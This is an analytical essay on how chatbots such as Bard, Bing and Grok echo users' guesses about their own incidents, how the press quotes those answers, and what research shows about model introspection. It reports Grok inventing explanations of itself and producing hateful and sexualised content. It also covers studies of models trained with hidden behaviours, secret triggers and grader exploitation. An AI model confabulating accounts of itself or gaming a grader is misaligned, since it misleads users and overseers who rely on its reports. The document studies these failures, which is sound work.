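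An instruction to count each source once helped Haiku when the reports were copies. It made Opus and Sol worse when the reports contained separate information, because they followed it and discarded that information. Shao and colleagues therefore advise against giving the instruction to every model. The best results also depend on information about how the reports are linked, which search results don't provide. Posts about a suspension have no labels showing which users had read which other posts. When the experimenters replaced most of the numbers with verbal descriptions of dependence, Opus and Sol matched the exact answer in only 319 and 435 of 998 puzzles, respectively. This was partly because the missing numbers made an exact match much harder, and both models still gave linked reports less weight than separate ones.

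Another approach is to remove the copies before the model reads them. In a simulated news stream, Metales and colleagues grouped near-identical reports and showed each model only the earliest from every group. The share of copied false claims that the models accepted fell by 10 to 24 percentage points, and the average loss of true claims was at most 4.2 points. A developer could do the same with search results, so that ten reposts of one theory about Gaza reached the chatbot as a single post.

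Rewording defeats the simple detector, which linked 92% of lightly edited reprints to their originals but none of the 600 rewrites that three language models had produced. A second test measured how many of an article's names, dates and figures were missing from the earlier one. It caught 91% of one model's rewrites and wrongly flagged only 1 of 100 independent reports. But it caught only 17% of the articles that journalists had written from a shared source, because journalists tend to add details of their own. A Grok reply of two or three sentences would give the second test few names or figures to compare.

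## How the press and the chatbot came to cite each other

When a chatbot searches for news about itself, it may find its own earlier words quoted by reporters. This can lead to circular reporting, in which a claim seems to have several sources that all go back to one. Wikipedia has long had the same problem. A journalist copies an unsourced sentence from a Wikipedia article, and an editor later cites the journalist as the source for it.

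For a chatbot incident, the loop has four links:

1. Users guess at the cause.
2. The chatbot finds a guess and repeats it in the first person.
3. Reporters quote the chatbot.
4. The same chatbot, or another one, finds the reports and cites them.

The loop can also start at the second link, because a reason the chatbot made up spreads as easily as one it found. The third link does the most to make the claim look respectable, because it puts a stranger's guess on a newspaper's website. Most of the models that Schuster and colleagues tested preferred newspapers to individuals as sources.

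### Bard, Bing and a joke

Google opened its chatbot Bard to the public as a preview on 21 March 2023. Juan Buis, who writes the text in apps for a living, asked it how long Google would take to shut it down. The question was partly a joke, because Google is known for discontinuing its products. Bard wrongly replied that Google had already shut it down on 21 March, less than six months after its launch, because too few people had adopted it. When Buis asked for more reasons, Bard gave him a list.

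Windows Central's *Google Bard says it's 'already shut down' in obvious mistake* traced the claim to a comment on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, where somebody had joked that Google would close Bard in a year. According to The Verge's *Google and Microsoft’s chatbots are already citing one another* (2023), somebody else had used ChatGPT to write a fake news report of the closure. Bard may have got details such as the poor adoption from that report, since the joke would not obviously have provided them.

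Sean Endicott updated his Windows Central article at 7:25 a.m. Eastern time on 22 March, after Tom Warren, an editor at The Verge, asked Microsoft's Bing chatbot about Bard. Bing replied that Google had shut Bard down, and cited a news report about how Bard had wrongly made the same claim.

Endicott had written the report himself, as he explained in Windows Central's *Google Bard and Bing Chat made it look like I shared fake* (2023). Bing gave the link without the headline, so anyone who didn't click would have taken him for the source of the false claim. After about a day, Bing began to answer that it couldn't comment. Later it said correctly that Bard was still running and had made an error, citing the same article. It listed a copy on MSN first among its sources and the original fifth, so a reader counting links would have counted one report twice.

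The Verge has a shorter timeline, in which Bing corrected itself while the reporter was still writing the story. Both accounts may be right, because the answers were changing quickly and may have differed between users.

Endicott had done nothing wrong. The article included Bard's false statement and plainly explained that it was false. Bing used the statement first and the explanation later. Today's chatbots would be less likely to misread such a clear article, but they would have more trouble with one whose headline asserts the mistaken claim.

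### "Instructed by my creators"

On 14 May 2025, Grok started bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about baseball, the Pope and HBO. xAI blamed an unauthorised change made at 3:15 that morning, Pacific time. The company took nearly two days to give this explanation, according to a news report carried by TRT Afrika. In the meantime, reporters had asked Grok about the replies.

Fortune printed all five paragraphs of Grok's reply about 29 hours after the change, in *Elon Musk’s AI says it was ‘instructed by my creators at xAI’* (Nolan and Smith, 2025). According to the reply, xAI had instructed Grok to accept the genocide narrative as real, the instruction conflicted with Grok's design, and the company had since dealt with the problem. Fortune attributed the explanation to Grok in its headline, and noted further down that the cause wasn't clear and that xAI had not responded.

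Nolan and Smith did, however, agree with Grok that the fault appeared to be over, introducing the point with "Like Grok said". As evidence, they cited a new reply in which Grok called the genocide claim widely debunked. But they had asked about the claim directly, so the reply didn't test whether Grok would still raise it unprompted, which was the original fault.

Mediaite's *Elon Musk’s Grok AI Can’t Stop Talking About ‘White Genocide’* (2025) printed a different explanation from Grok without comment. According to this explanation, a fine-tuning update (extra training on top of the main training) had given too much weight to a "topic cluster" and triggered a rule about context. It sounds more expert than the explanation in Fortune, but it fits xAI's later statement less well.

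CNBC's *Musk's Grok AI chatbot says it ‘appears that I was instructed'* (2025) shows some of the sources Grok was drawing on. Its replies on the Wednesday cited X users' posts and press reports of its odd behaviour, and stated that these suggested "a deliberate adjustment in my programming or training data". They named Musk's influence as a likely source, given his public statements. Any reader of the same posts could have drawn that conclusion, and the word "appears" made it fairly clear that this was an inference. By Thursday morning, Grok's replies to CNBC denied that it was programmed to promote such ideas.

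An NDTV (2025) story from that week quoted Grok, and Grok later cited the story. The story included a user's guess that Musk had been "fiddling" with Grok until it broke, and it quoted Grok as saying that "Reports on X indicate" Musk may have influenced the instruction. In the later answer, which a user shared online, Grok denied that xAI had given it any such instruction and blamed a glitch. The answer linked to two news stories, and the link to NDTV's followed a passage about a South African court ruling that had called the genocide claims "imagined". NDTV had mentioned the ruling only in a quotation from Grok.

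The ruling exists, so the circular citation did no harm on that point. But Grok also denied an instruction while linking to a story that reported it, much as Bing had done with Endicott's article. The tests by Abbas and colleagues showed that a model can cite a page that had no influence on its answer. The link is therefore good evidence that the story had reached Grok, but weaker evidence that it shaped the reply.

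Other outlets also spread the first explanation. International Business Times' *Musk's AI Blames CEO After Glitch Causes Grok to Sound Off* put Grok's sentence about the conflicting instruction directly under its headline. A reader who saw that sentence there and in NDTV had seen two publishers quote the same chatbot.

The report on TRT Afrika's site was more careful and warned that Grok might be making up its explanation. 404 Media asked researchers instead. Matthew Guzdial of the University of Alberta thought someone was adding text about white genocide in front of users' prompts. This was also a guess, but Guzdial presented it as one and didn't claim to remember the event.

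### The suspension in the headlines

Three months later, The Hill asked Grok why X had removed its account. Grok said the reason was unclear, but then gave one, citing "Grok itself" in posts that had since disappeared. The third-person wording is odd but accurate, since the model had no memory of writing those posts.

X's search presumably doesn't return deleted posts, so Grok had probably found a user's post or a news report describing them. NBC News' *xAI's Grok offers political explanations for why it was pulled offline*, for example, noted that some of the replies were gone by Monday evening. The Hill then printed Grok's answer, which put the Gaza theory into one more article that a later search could find, but it followed the answer with Musk's remark that Grok didn't know the reason.

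Most outlets had much the same material but wrote very different headlines. Arab News' *xAI temporarily suspends Grok after Gaza genocide remarks* (2025) attributed the suspension to xAI, although the notice came from X.

| Outlet | Headline or summary line | How it treats the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Mediaite | "Grok Says It Was Suspended For Accusing Israel and US of Genocide" | Attributes it to Grok |
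| Herbert | "claims it was suspended from X for accusing Israel of genocide" | Attributes it to Grok |
| NBC News | "offers political explanations for why it was pulled offline" | Attributes several to Grok |
| *Chatbot Grok stirs confusion over suspension after Gaza claims* | The title itself | Reports confusion, hints at Gaza |
| Arab News | "suspends Grok after Gaza genocide remarks" | Implies Gaza by the order of events |
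| The New Arab | "suspended on X over posts accusing Israel of Gaza genocide" | States Gaza as fact |
| South China Morning Post | "The suspension came after an update loosened Grok’s filters" | Presents the update as the background |
| The Daily Beast | "X Suspends Elon’s Chatbot After Grok Spews Hate Speech Again" | Implies hate speech |

The New Arab's "over" leaves no doubt about the cause, yet the article has nothing to support it except Grok's replies.

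The South China Morning Post's summary line goes on to say that the update made Grok blunt about Gaza and so triggered flags for hate speech. AFP had attributed this claim to Grok, and its text under the summary line says that there was no official explanation. Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, ran AFP's report under the "stirs confusion" headline. Somebody in Hong Kong seems to have dropped the attribution when condensing the story into one sentence.

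In a headline, "after" suggests a cause without stating one. Readers learn very little from it here, because Grok had been posting about Gaza for months and a suspension on almost any day would have come after remarks about Gaza.

The Daily Beast got the order of events wrong as well. It wrote in its first sentence that X banned the chatbot "after Grok itself admitted" to hate speech, but the reply it relied on includes the words "I'm back", so the supposed admission came after the ban. Gizmodo wrote that X had suspended the chatbot "for what it vaguely described as" inappropriate posts. The description was Grok's, but most readers would take "it" to mean X.

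*Why You Can't Trust a Chatbot to Talk About Itself* criticised NBC News for writing about Grok as if it were a person with a consistent point of view. The headline does read that way, but the article is better, since it reports that Grok returned with "a variety of explanations" and that X had not addressed the matter.

Headlines matter to the loop because they are often the first thing a search returns. A chatbot that reads only titles and short extracts could miss the attribution that a careful reporter put later in the article.

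The evidence for each link is uneven, and weakest for the suspension:

| Link | Bard and Bing, March 2023 | Grok, May 2025 | Grok, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users post a guess or joke | Documented | Documented | Likely, but no report quotes a user giving the Gaza theory before Grok did |
| The chatbot repeats it | Documented | Documented for Musk's role, which Grok credited to posts on X | Inferred, with the best evidence for "dumb error" |
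| Reporters quote the chatbot | Documented | Documented | Documented |
| A chatbot uses the reports | Documented, since Bing cited one | Grok cited reports, but their effect on its answers is inferred | Inferred from the reply to The Hill |

### An apology on request

On 28 December 2025, Grok generated and posted a sexualised image of two young girls at a user's request. Within days, the account posted a letter addressed to "Dear Community" that expressed "deep" regret, put the girls' ages at 12 to 16 and said xAI was reviewing the matter. The press reported the letter as an apology, under headlines such as The Hill's *Musk’s AI chatbot Grok apologizes after generating sexualized image of young girls* and, for a Los Angeles Times story by Christopher, *Elon Musk company bot apologizes for sharing sexualized images of children*.

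Grok wrote the letter because a user asked for it. Techdirt's *Journalistic Malpractice* (2026) quotes the prompt, which requested "a heartfelt apology note that explains what happened". Another user asked for "a defiant non-apology" and got one. Orland's *No, Grok can’t really “apologize” for posting non-consensual sexual images* (2026) opens with this second letter, in which Grok dismissed the images as "just pixels" and suggested that its critics log off. Other users had the apology rewritten in the voice of Jar Jar Binks, a comic character from *Star Wars*. The remorse went away when the request changed, which suggests that it came from the prompt.

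The Hill's article does say that a user had asked for the apology, though its headline doesn't.

A separate Grok reply on Friday 2 January caused as much trouble. It read, "As noted, we've identified lapses in safeguards and are urgently fixing them". CBS News' *Grok chatbot allowed users to create digitally altered photos of minors* called this an "admission". Fatimah (2026), in *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images*, wrote for the German broadcaster DW that Grok was "searching for solutions". Nobody at xAI is known to have noted anything by then, so "As noted" may well refer to an earlier reply by Grok.

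Reuters attributed the explanation to the chatbot in its headline, *Grok says safeguard lapses led to images of 'minors in minimal clothing'* (Mishra and Sriram, 2026), but its reporters also asked xAI, which replied "Legacy Media Lies". The Canadian news site CTVNews.ca asked whether a spokesperson or the AI had written Grok's statement, and received the same reply.

The question was sensible because xAI had used Grok's account for a real company apology in July 2025. Ars Technica checked the feeds of Grok, xAI, X's safety team and Musk for *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids; dril mocks Grok's "apology"* (2026), and found no official acknowledgement this time.

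There was little sign of an urgent repair either. Techdirt cites a Wired count of at least 90 images of women in swimsuits or partly undressed that Grok published in under five minutes on the following Tuesday. xAI restricted image editing that week. On 14 January it announced technical measures against such edits of real people, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026). xAI's engineers may have been working on the problem since New Year, but Grok had no known way to get that information.

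The journalist Parker Molloy collected the headlines in *Grok Can't Apologize. Grok Isn't Sentient*. Molloy mainly objects that "Grok says" leads readers to believe somebody at xAI has found the problem and is dealing with it, when the company had only insulted the people asking. Molloy would have led with that response instead. Orland similarly objects that treating a chatbot as its own "spokesperson" lets xAI avoid responsibility.

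Both are right about this, and the complaint doesn't depend on Molloy's further argument that Grok can't say or blame anything because it isn't sentient. An intern who knew nothing about the case would be just as bad a source on what xAI was doing about it.

According to Techdirt, Reuters later changed its headline and added better reporting. The original wording remained in the web address, and it is still the headline on the copy published by CP24, another Canadian outlet. A search can therefore still find the uncorrected version.

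### The word salad

On Wednesday 19 August 2026, some users of Grok Lite began getting strings of unrelated words. One had asked for a PDF and got several paragraphs that started with planets and cheese. TechCrunch reported the fault but couldn't reproduce it, so the evidence for the symptoms came from users. The only evidence for the cause was a reply from the Grok account, which called the text "a rare temporary generation glitch".

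As that reply spread, some outlets began to treat it as an official statement from xAI. Gizmodo's *Grok Is Having a Hard Time* credited it to the Grok account and compared asking a chatbot why it is malfunctioning to asking a dog to do maths. The American Bazaar's *Grok users report nonsensical responses from the chatbot* (2026) presented the same words as a statement from "the company". Begeek's *Grok déraille chez certains utilisateurs et génère du charabia* (2026) also said that xAI had described the bug as rare and temporary.

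The fault then appeared in an incident monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Grok Chatbot Malfunctions, Sends Gibberish Responses to Users* (2026) says xAI had acknowledged the bug, which "has since been resolved". The OECD warns that the monitor's contents are not its official views.

The reply reads like an automated one, though a person at xAI could have written it. It begins "That pure word salad", as if answering one user's complaint, and recommends starting a fresh chat. It also cites xAI's status page, which showed no incidents, and a company announcing a bug probably wouldn't cite a page that didn't list it.

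The explanation also contains almost no information, since "generation glitch" means only that something went wrong while Grok was generating text. The basis for the OECD summary's claim that the problem was over is unclear. Grok had written that the gibberish "usually clears right away", but The American Bazaar reported that it continued for some users after they refreshed the page.

No one has found a chatbot citing any of these reports as proof of the glitch, so the evidence here shows only part of the loop. A chatbot that did so could now cite a newspaper and an international organisation as its sources.

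### Should reporters quote a chatbot at all?

Reporters have good reason to quote Grok's explanations. @grok posts in public under its owner's brand, and many people use it to check facts. When its posts accuse Musk of censorship, or give users contradictory answers about whether X suspended it, that is news about the product. The posts may also disappear. Several of the August replies survive only in reporters' copies, without which nobody could compare Grok's explanations.

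All of this justifies reporting what Grok said, which a reporter can confirm by reading the posts, but not presenting its explanation as the reason X suspended the account. That decision was made inside X, and Grok's repetition of a guess adds no evidence about the reason for it. A company's refusal to comment is more reliable information than its chatbot's explanation, though reporters may be tempted to use the explanation when the company won't give one.

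A useful quotation would also include the user's prompt. In January, the prompt included the words "write a heartfelt apology," which changed the meaning of the chatbot's reply. Most of the August 2025 stories left out the user's wording.

Endicott's article was very clear, but Bing still took the false claim from it. This supports a stricter view, that chatbots' explanations should be kept out of the news altogether because attribution protects human readers better than it protects other chatbots. But Bing later gave a correct answer that cited the same article. If Endicott had not reported Bard's mistake, Bing might have had only the joke and the fake news story to go on.

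## When a chatbot's account of itself carries information of its own

In February 2025, Grok correctly reported its instruction about sources on Musk and Trump, so a rule of never believing a chatbot about itself would have failed then. According to Fortune (2025), xAI's Babuschkin blamed a former OpenAI employee who had added the instruction without asking anyone.

Outsiders can read news coverage, but they may not be able to read a chatbot's system prompt. The chatbot may therefore be the only source they can question about its instructions. However, it is hard to tell whether an instruction it reports was copied from the prompt or invented.

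### The instruction Tufekci obtained

During the "white genocide" affair of May 2025, Zeynep Tufekci, a Princeton professor and New York Times columnist, got Grok to print what it presented as the exact text of its system prompt. The text, quoted in Landymore's *Grok AI Claims Elon Musk Told It to Go on Lunatic Rants*, instructed Grok to "accept the narrative of 'white genocide' in South Africa as real" and to reflect this view "even if the query is unrelated". Grok said the text was added on Wednesday, the day the trouble started. Tufekci warned that Grok might have made it up.

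xAI had not commented when Landymore's story came out. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* quotes the statement that the company posted late on Thursday, which allows a comparison.

| Point | Grok's text | xAI's statement | Could Grok have inferred it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | A line in the system prompt | An unauthorised change to the prompt of the bot on X | Yes, since users and reporters already suspected tampering |
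| Date | Wednesday | Wednesday 14 May, about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time | Yes, at least the day |
| Subject | "White genocide" and the "Kill the Boer" chant | "a political topic" | Yes, from its own replies |
| Scope | Unrelated queries too | Not mentioned | Yes, from its own replies |
| Wording | Two full sentences | Not given | Hardly |

Grok could have worked out from the day's news everything that xAI confirmed. It could hardly have guessed the instruction's wording, but xAI has not released that. The match between Grok's explanation and what xAI confirmed is good evidence that the explanation was right, but weak evidence that Grok had read the instruction. CNBC got similar answers using several user accounts, but one of its prompts asked whether someone had programmed Grok to discuss "white genocide", and the replies cited users' posts and press reports.

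Researchers have also reproduced the behaviour, according to Talking Points Memo's *Grok’s ‘White Genocide’ Responses Show How Generative AI Can Be Weaponized*. They got similar rants by adding a sentence before ordinary prompts that told the model to treat the genocide claims as true, so an instruction of this sort is enough to cause the behaviour. Their sentence differed from the one Tufekci obtained, so many wordings would probably work. The experiment therefore can't show which one xAI's employee used.

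Colin Fraser, a data scientist at Meta, thought Grok had invented the wording but had pieced together what "basically happened". According to Landymore, Fraser suspected the instruction had gone to a separate model, which searched X and the web and passed a "Post Analysis" to the model writing the reply. If so, the model that answered Tufekci never had the instruction in its context, and its "verbatim" text must have been a reconstruction. xAI didn't specify in its statement which stage the change affected.

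Fraser had picked up the term "Post Analysis" from Grok's replies, and it may be the most informative thing Grok wrote that week. The prompts that xAI published afterwards had a separate analysis stage. Users had little way of knowing this beforehand, and nobody seems to have been asking about it, so Grok had probably taken the term from its context.

### Can a model observe its own workings?

Users more often ask why a chatbot gave a certain answer, and the reason may not appear anywhere in its context. Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argued that models can't answer such questions because they generate an explanation without inspecting the process that produced the answer. Sarkar calls these explanations "exoplanations" because they come from outside the thing they explain. The paper's example is a filing by two New York lawyers that cited cases ChatGPT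 had invented. Someone had checked the cases by asking ChatGPT whether they were real, and it said they were.

Sarkar makes the argument conditional on the second run having no access to the information behind the first. This is surely true of the training data, but less obviously true of the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while reading and writing. A model asked to explain its answer reads the original question again, so it may repeat some of the same computation. Researchers can test whether the explanation uses any of it.

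Eftekharizadeh tested it on four models with 2,116 multiple-choice questions. Each question appeared below a sentence in which an expert endorsed one of the wrong answers. Three of the models chose that answer 64 to 68 percentage points more often because of the sentence. When asked why they had chosen it, three of the four mentioned the expert in at most 1.8% of cases, and the fourth did so in 6.4%. The sentence was still in the context, so the models could have identified the cause, but having it there evidently didn't make a true explanation likely.

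These results support Sarkar in practice but don't prove the general claim. A model could use the expert's opinion while writing its explanation and never mention it. Eftekharizadeh looked for signs of this inside the models. In the most promising case, shifting the activations along a direction that encoded the expert's choice had a clear effect, but a direction fitted to scrambled labels produced 61% to 76% of that effect. The study leaves open whether the models had any access to the cause when they wrote their explanations.

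Sarkar denies that chatbots have what is called privileged access, meaning information about their own workings that an outside observer of their outputs lacks. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) compares it to hunger, which people notice without having to watch themselves eat. Testing for privileged access requires comparing the model with an outside observer, because a correct self-report alone doesn't establish it. One group of researchers found that a model could tell whether its software was picking words with a lot of randomness or a little, but a second model that read the same prompt and text could tell just as well.

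Tests that include this comparison have given mixed results, as the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) concludes. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model did, even though the second had trained on the first one's outputs. But when researchers asked models which sentences were grammatical, a model's answers matched its own word probabilities no better than they matched other models'.

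Another method, "concept injection", adds the pattern for some concept to a model's activations and tests whether the model notices anything. According to the summary by Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, models noticed about 20% of the time and raised no false alarms in the control runs. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) counts a report as introspection only if it is accurate and the model did not arrive at it by reading its own output. But Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, found that models could not reliably distinguish tampering with their activations from odd changes to the text they were reading, so they may just notice that something is unusual. In another test, where models predicted labels derived from their own activations, simple classifiers that saw only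 the input did equally well.

### Training models to describe themselves

Some researchers accept that models explain themselves badly and try to train them to do better. The table gives the main results from three of these projects.

| Study | What the model had to report | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | How its answer would change without a hint | 83.4% exactly right | 58.1% for a different trained model, 8.9% without training |
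| Li and colleagues | How its answer would change if an experimenter replaced some activations | 64.0% exactly right | 54.1% for a different trained model, 5.0% without training |
| Shenoy and colleagues | A hidden behaviour from its training | 59% found | 53% for the next-best auditing tool |
| Kutsyk and Zieliński | A hidden behaviour from its training | Found with 66% of prompts | 39% for the method of Shenoy and colleagues |

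The first row is the most relevant to echoes. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) added a line such as "Hint: A" to multiple-choice questions and recorded whether a model's answer changed when they removed it. They then trained the model to predict whether its answer would change. This is close to asking a chatbot about the third condition for an echo, for example, "Would you have blamed Gaza if you had not read that post?" A chatbot that answered such questions reliably could identify its own echoes.

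That is some way off. The model in this test, Qwen3-8B, is small, the hints all had one simple form, and without training it almost never predicted that a hint would change its answer. The advantage of self-explanation also seems to come from similarity between the explaining model and the model being explained. In a third task, describing what internal features of Llama 3.1 8B respond to, the earlier Llama 3 8B scored 77.0 and Llama 3.1 itself scored 76.2, so a closely related model apparently has much the same access as the model itself. The trained copy was also explaining the original model, which is slightly different from explaining itself.

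Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) dealt with this last problem in *Introspective Coupling*. They trained a model on explanations of its own earlier behaviour, with a penalty for changing its ordinary answers. Its behaviour still drifted a little, so some of the old explanations no longer fitted. In those cases, the model's explanations matched its new behaviour 79% of the time for questions with hints, 82% for moral judgements of Reddit posts and 63% for refusals. Without the penalty, the explanations fitted the old behaviour better.

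Guo and colleagues also copied activations from one run of the model into another. Copies that changed the answer tended to change the explanation in the same direction, with a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 in the model trained without the penalty. This is fairly direct evidence against a general version of Sarkar's claim, since the explanation and the answer depend on some of the same internal computations. But this result required special training, and they don't claim that the model has complete access to its computations.

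The other two projects concern habits that a model learned in training. *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave hundreds of copies of a model one known quirk each, then trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights, that made each copy state its quirk when asked. The adapter also worked on models with quirks that were not in its training data. On a benchmark of 56 models trained to hide a worrying behaviour, it produced at least one correct description for 50 of them. The 59% in the table is the success rate of an AI investigator that used the adapter and had ten guesses per model.

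A harder case was a model whose training to exploit an automatic grader's flaws had given it 52 separate biases. The model reported 16 of them with the adapter and 2 without it. It never reported that it was trying to get high scores from the grader, which was the reason for all 52 biases.

False confessions are the main problem with this method. Kutsyk and Zieliński tried the adapter on eight models, one of which had no hidden behaviour, and found that 59% of the resulting reports described behaviours the models didn't have. For two models, at least 99% of the reports were false confessions. Their own method, which makes a new adapter for each model from that model's training data, cut the overall share of false confessions to 29%. An investigator who didn't already know the models' hidden behaviours would still have trouble knowing which reports to believe.

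Kutsyk and Zieliński also checked whether the reports merely echoed the training data. They tested the reports at five points while one model was learning to answer in French after a secret code word. At most 8% of prompts produced a correct report before the model had properly learned the habit, and more than half did afterwards. An adapter that only repeated its training data should have done about equally well at every point. The result comes from a single behaviour, but it is consistent with the reports depending on what the model had learned by then.

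### Why self-knowledge would not explain a suspension

Even a Grok that could report every step of its own computation would not know why X suspended its account. Let Z be X's reason, C the model's context and R its reply. For a given set of weights, the reason can affect the reply only through the context, so

I(Z; R) ≤ I(Z; C)

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. The reply can't reveal more about X's reason than the context does. If the context contains only users' guesses, better introspection lets the model report those guesses, and its use of them, more faithfully.

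If a model could accurately describe the kinds of post it tends to write, its account could indicate which rules it was most likely to break, which might narrow down the possible causes of an incident. But Grok's posts are public, so anyone could learn its habits by reading them.

Introspection is better suited to explaining the antisemitic posts of July 2025, because they were caused partly by how the model responded to its instructions. If the model had been trained the way Li and colleagues trained theirs, its account might have helped identify which instruction was to blame.

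### Checks that an investigator can make

Until then, a reporter or researcher has to test a chatbot's answer against outside evidence. The easiest check is to compare the time of the answer with the times of public posts that give the same explanation. If the first post to blame Gaza appeared after Grok's answer, Grok didn't copy it from users. If a post appeared earlier, Grok may or may not have copied it. Deleted posts make the check less reliable, since the first post may be gone.

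The next step is to look at the sources the chatbot retrieved, if the product lists them. A page that contains the same theory in the same words is a likely source. But experiments by Abbas and colleagues showed that a list of links doesn't establish which sources influenced the answer. The list may also leave out the thread and the system prompt, so an empty list doesn't prove that the model had a source of its own.

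Asking again with search turned off helps to separate these possibilities. If the theory disappears, the chatbot probably needed the search to produce it. If the chatbot repeats it, the theory may come from the thread, the instructions or the weights, or it may be an obvious guess. The test needs a fresh conversation, because the old one still contains the first answer. It is also hard to run on the @grok account, where Grok decides whether to search, so an investigator would have to use another version of the product, with different instructions. xAI's July 2025 rule against searching on questions about Grok had a similar effect, but users couldn't switch it on and off to compare.

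Asking the question again in fresh conversations, in neutral words, shows whether the first answer was a fluke. "What do you know about the suspension of this account?" is better than "Did they suspend you over Gaza?" If a chatbot were guessing among four equally likely reasons, five separate conversations would all give the same reason with probability 4 × (1/4)⁵, or about 0.4%, so five matching answers would be strong evidence against that kind of guessing. But chatbots guess some answers more often than others. If a model gives a technical fault as the reason 80% of the time without any evidence, all five answers will give that reason with probability 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

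Consistency also doesn't show where the answer came from. A chatbot will give the same answer in five conversations if it retrieves the same popular post each time, or if it reads the same true notice in its system prompt. The matching answers CNBC got from several accounts could have come from either source. Disagreement is more useful in one respect, because a chatbot that gives five different reasons can't be copying all of them from one record.

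Repetition is stronger evidence when the wording is identical. If Tufekci had asked again in several new conversations and got the same two sentences word for word each time, Grok would very probably have been copying them from somewhere. An investigator has to run this test before publishing the text, because afterwards the chatbot's search may find the published copy. Willison raised this doubt about the supposed prompt of Grok 4 Heavy.

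The best evidence is a specific detail that was not public when the chatbot gave it and that someone with access to the records later confirmed. The instruction Grok reported in February 2025 came close to this standard, and the mention of a "Post Analysis" may have met it, but Grok's claim about "X logs" in August did not.

Even here, a chatbot that answers thousands of people can be right by luck. If each answer contains a guessed detail with a 1% chance of being right, the chance that at least one of 100 independent answers is right is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. People are likely to share a screenshot of the correct one. The investigator should choose which answer to check before the facts come out, or count the wrong answers along with the right one.

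### Removing lines from the prompt

xAI had a much better method available in July 2025, when it wanted to know why Grok had praised Hitler. According to the statement in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July had brought some old instructions back into use. They stayed live for 16 hours. xAI noticed the posts on the morning of 8 July and ran "multiple ablations and experiments" to find the lines responsible. An ablation removes one part of a system to see what changes.

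For a prompt, the effect of line i is

effectᵢ = P(bad reply | all lines) − P(bad reply | all lines except i)

If 20% of test replies are antisemitic with the full prompt and 3% are when a certain line is removed, that line accounts for 17 percentage points. This test doesn't rely on the model's own explanation. However, removing one line at a time can miss a cause. If two lines each produce the same behaviour, removing either one changes nothing, so the tester also has to remove lines in combination.

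xAI blamed three lines. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and a third to reply like a human and keep the post engaging. xAI found that these led Grok to set aside its "core values" for the sake of an engaging answer, and to go along with hate speech already in the thread. The company published no figures, so outsiders can't tell how much each line contributed.

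Grok's later reply to one user was that xAI had fixed a bug in which "deprecated code" had turned it into "an unwitting echo for extremist posts". This reply was probably based on xAI's statement, in which the company also blamed "deprecated code" and Grok's susceptibility to users' posts. It summarized the statement fairly but added nothing for a user who had already read it.

An ablation also finds only the causes that the tester varies. On 12 July, Musk wrote that after several hours of work on the system prompt there was still "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level" (Maginative, 2025). This seems to conflict with a statement that blamed old instructions, but both could be right, since a line about offending people may be harmless in one model and disastrous in another. xAI changed the lines and kept the same model, so its test could identify only the lines as a cause.

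Outsiders couldn't repeat the experiment because they didn't have the full prompt. The line about political correctness was the one Willison could not find in xAI's published prompts. xAI didn't necessarily invent it, since the company had said the instructions came in through separate code. But readers had to trust xAI for the most important piece of evidence, and the company had an obvious interest in blaming an outdated instruction rather than its model.

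Alex Hanna, director of research at the Distributed AI Research Institute, thinks only disclosure by the companies can settle questions like these. The February case mostly supports this view. Users found the offending instruction before xAI explained it, but only because xAI had chosen not to hide its prompts, as Babuschkin pointed out at the time.

Disclosure has to be complete, and few companies come close. Willison wrote in 2026 that Anthropic was the only major lab to publish the system prompts of its chat products, apparently not counting xAI's incomplete collection. For the August suspension, even a complete archive of prompts would not be enough without X's moderation records.
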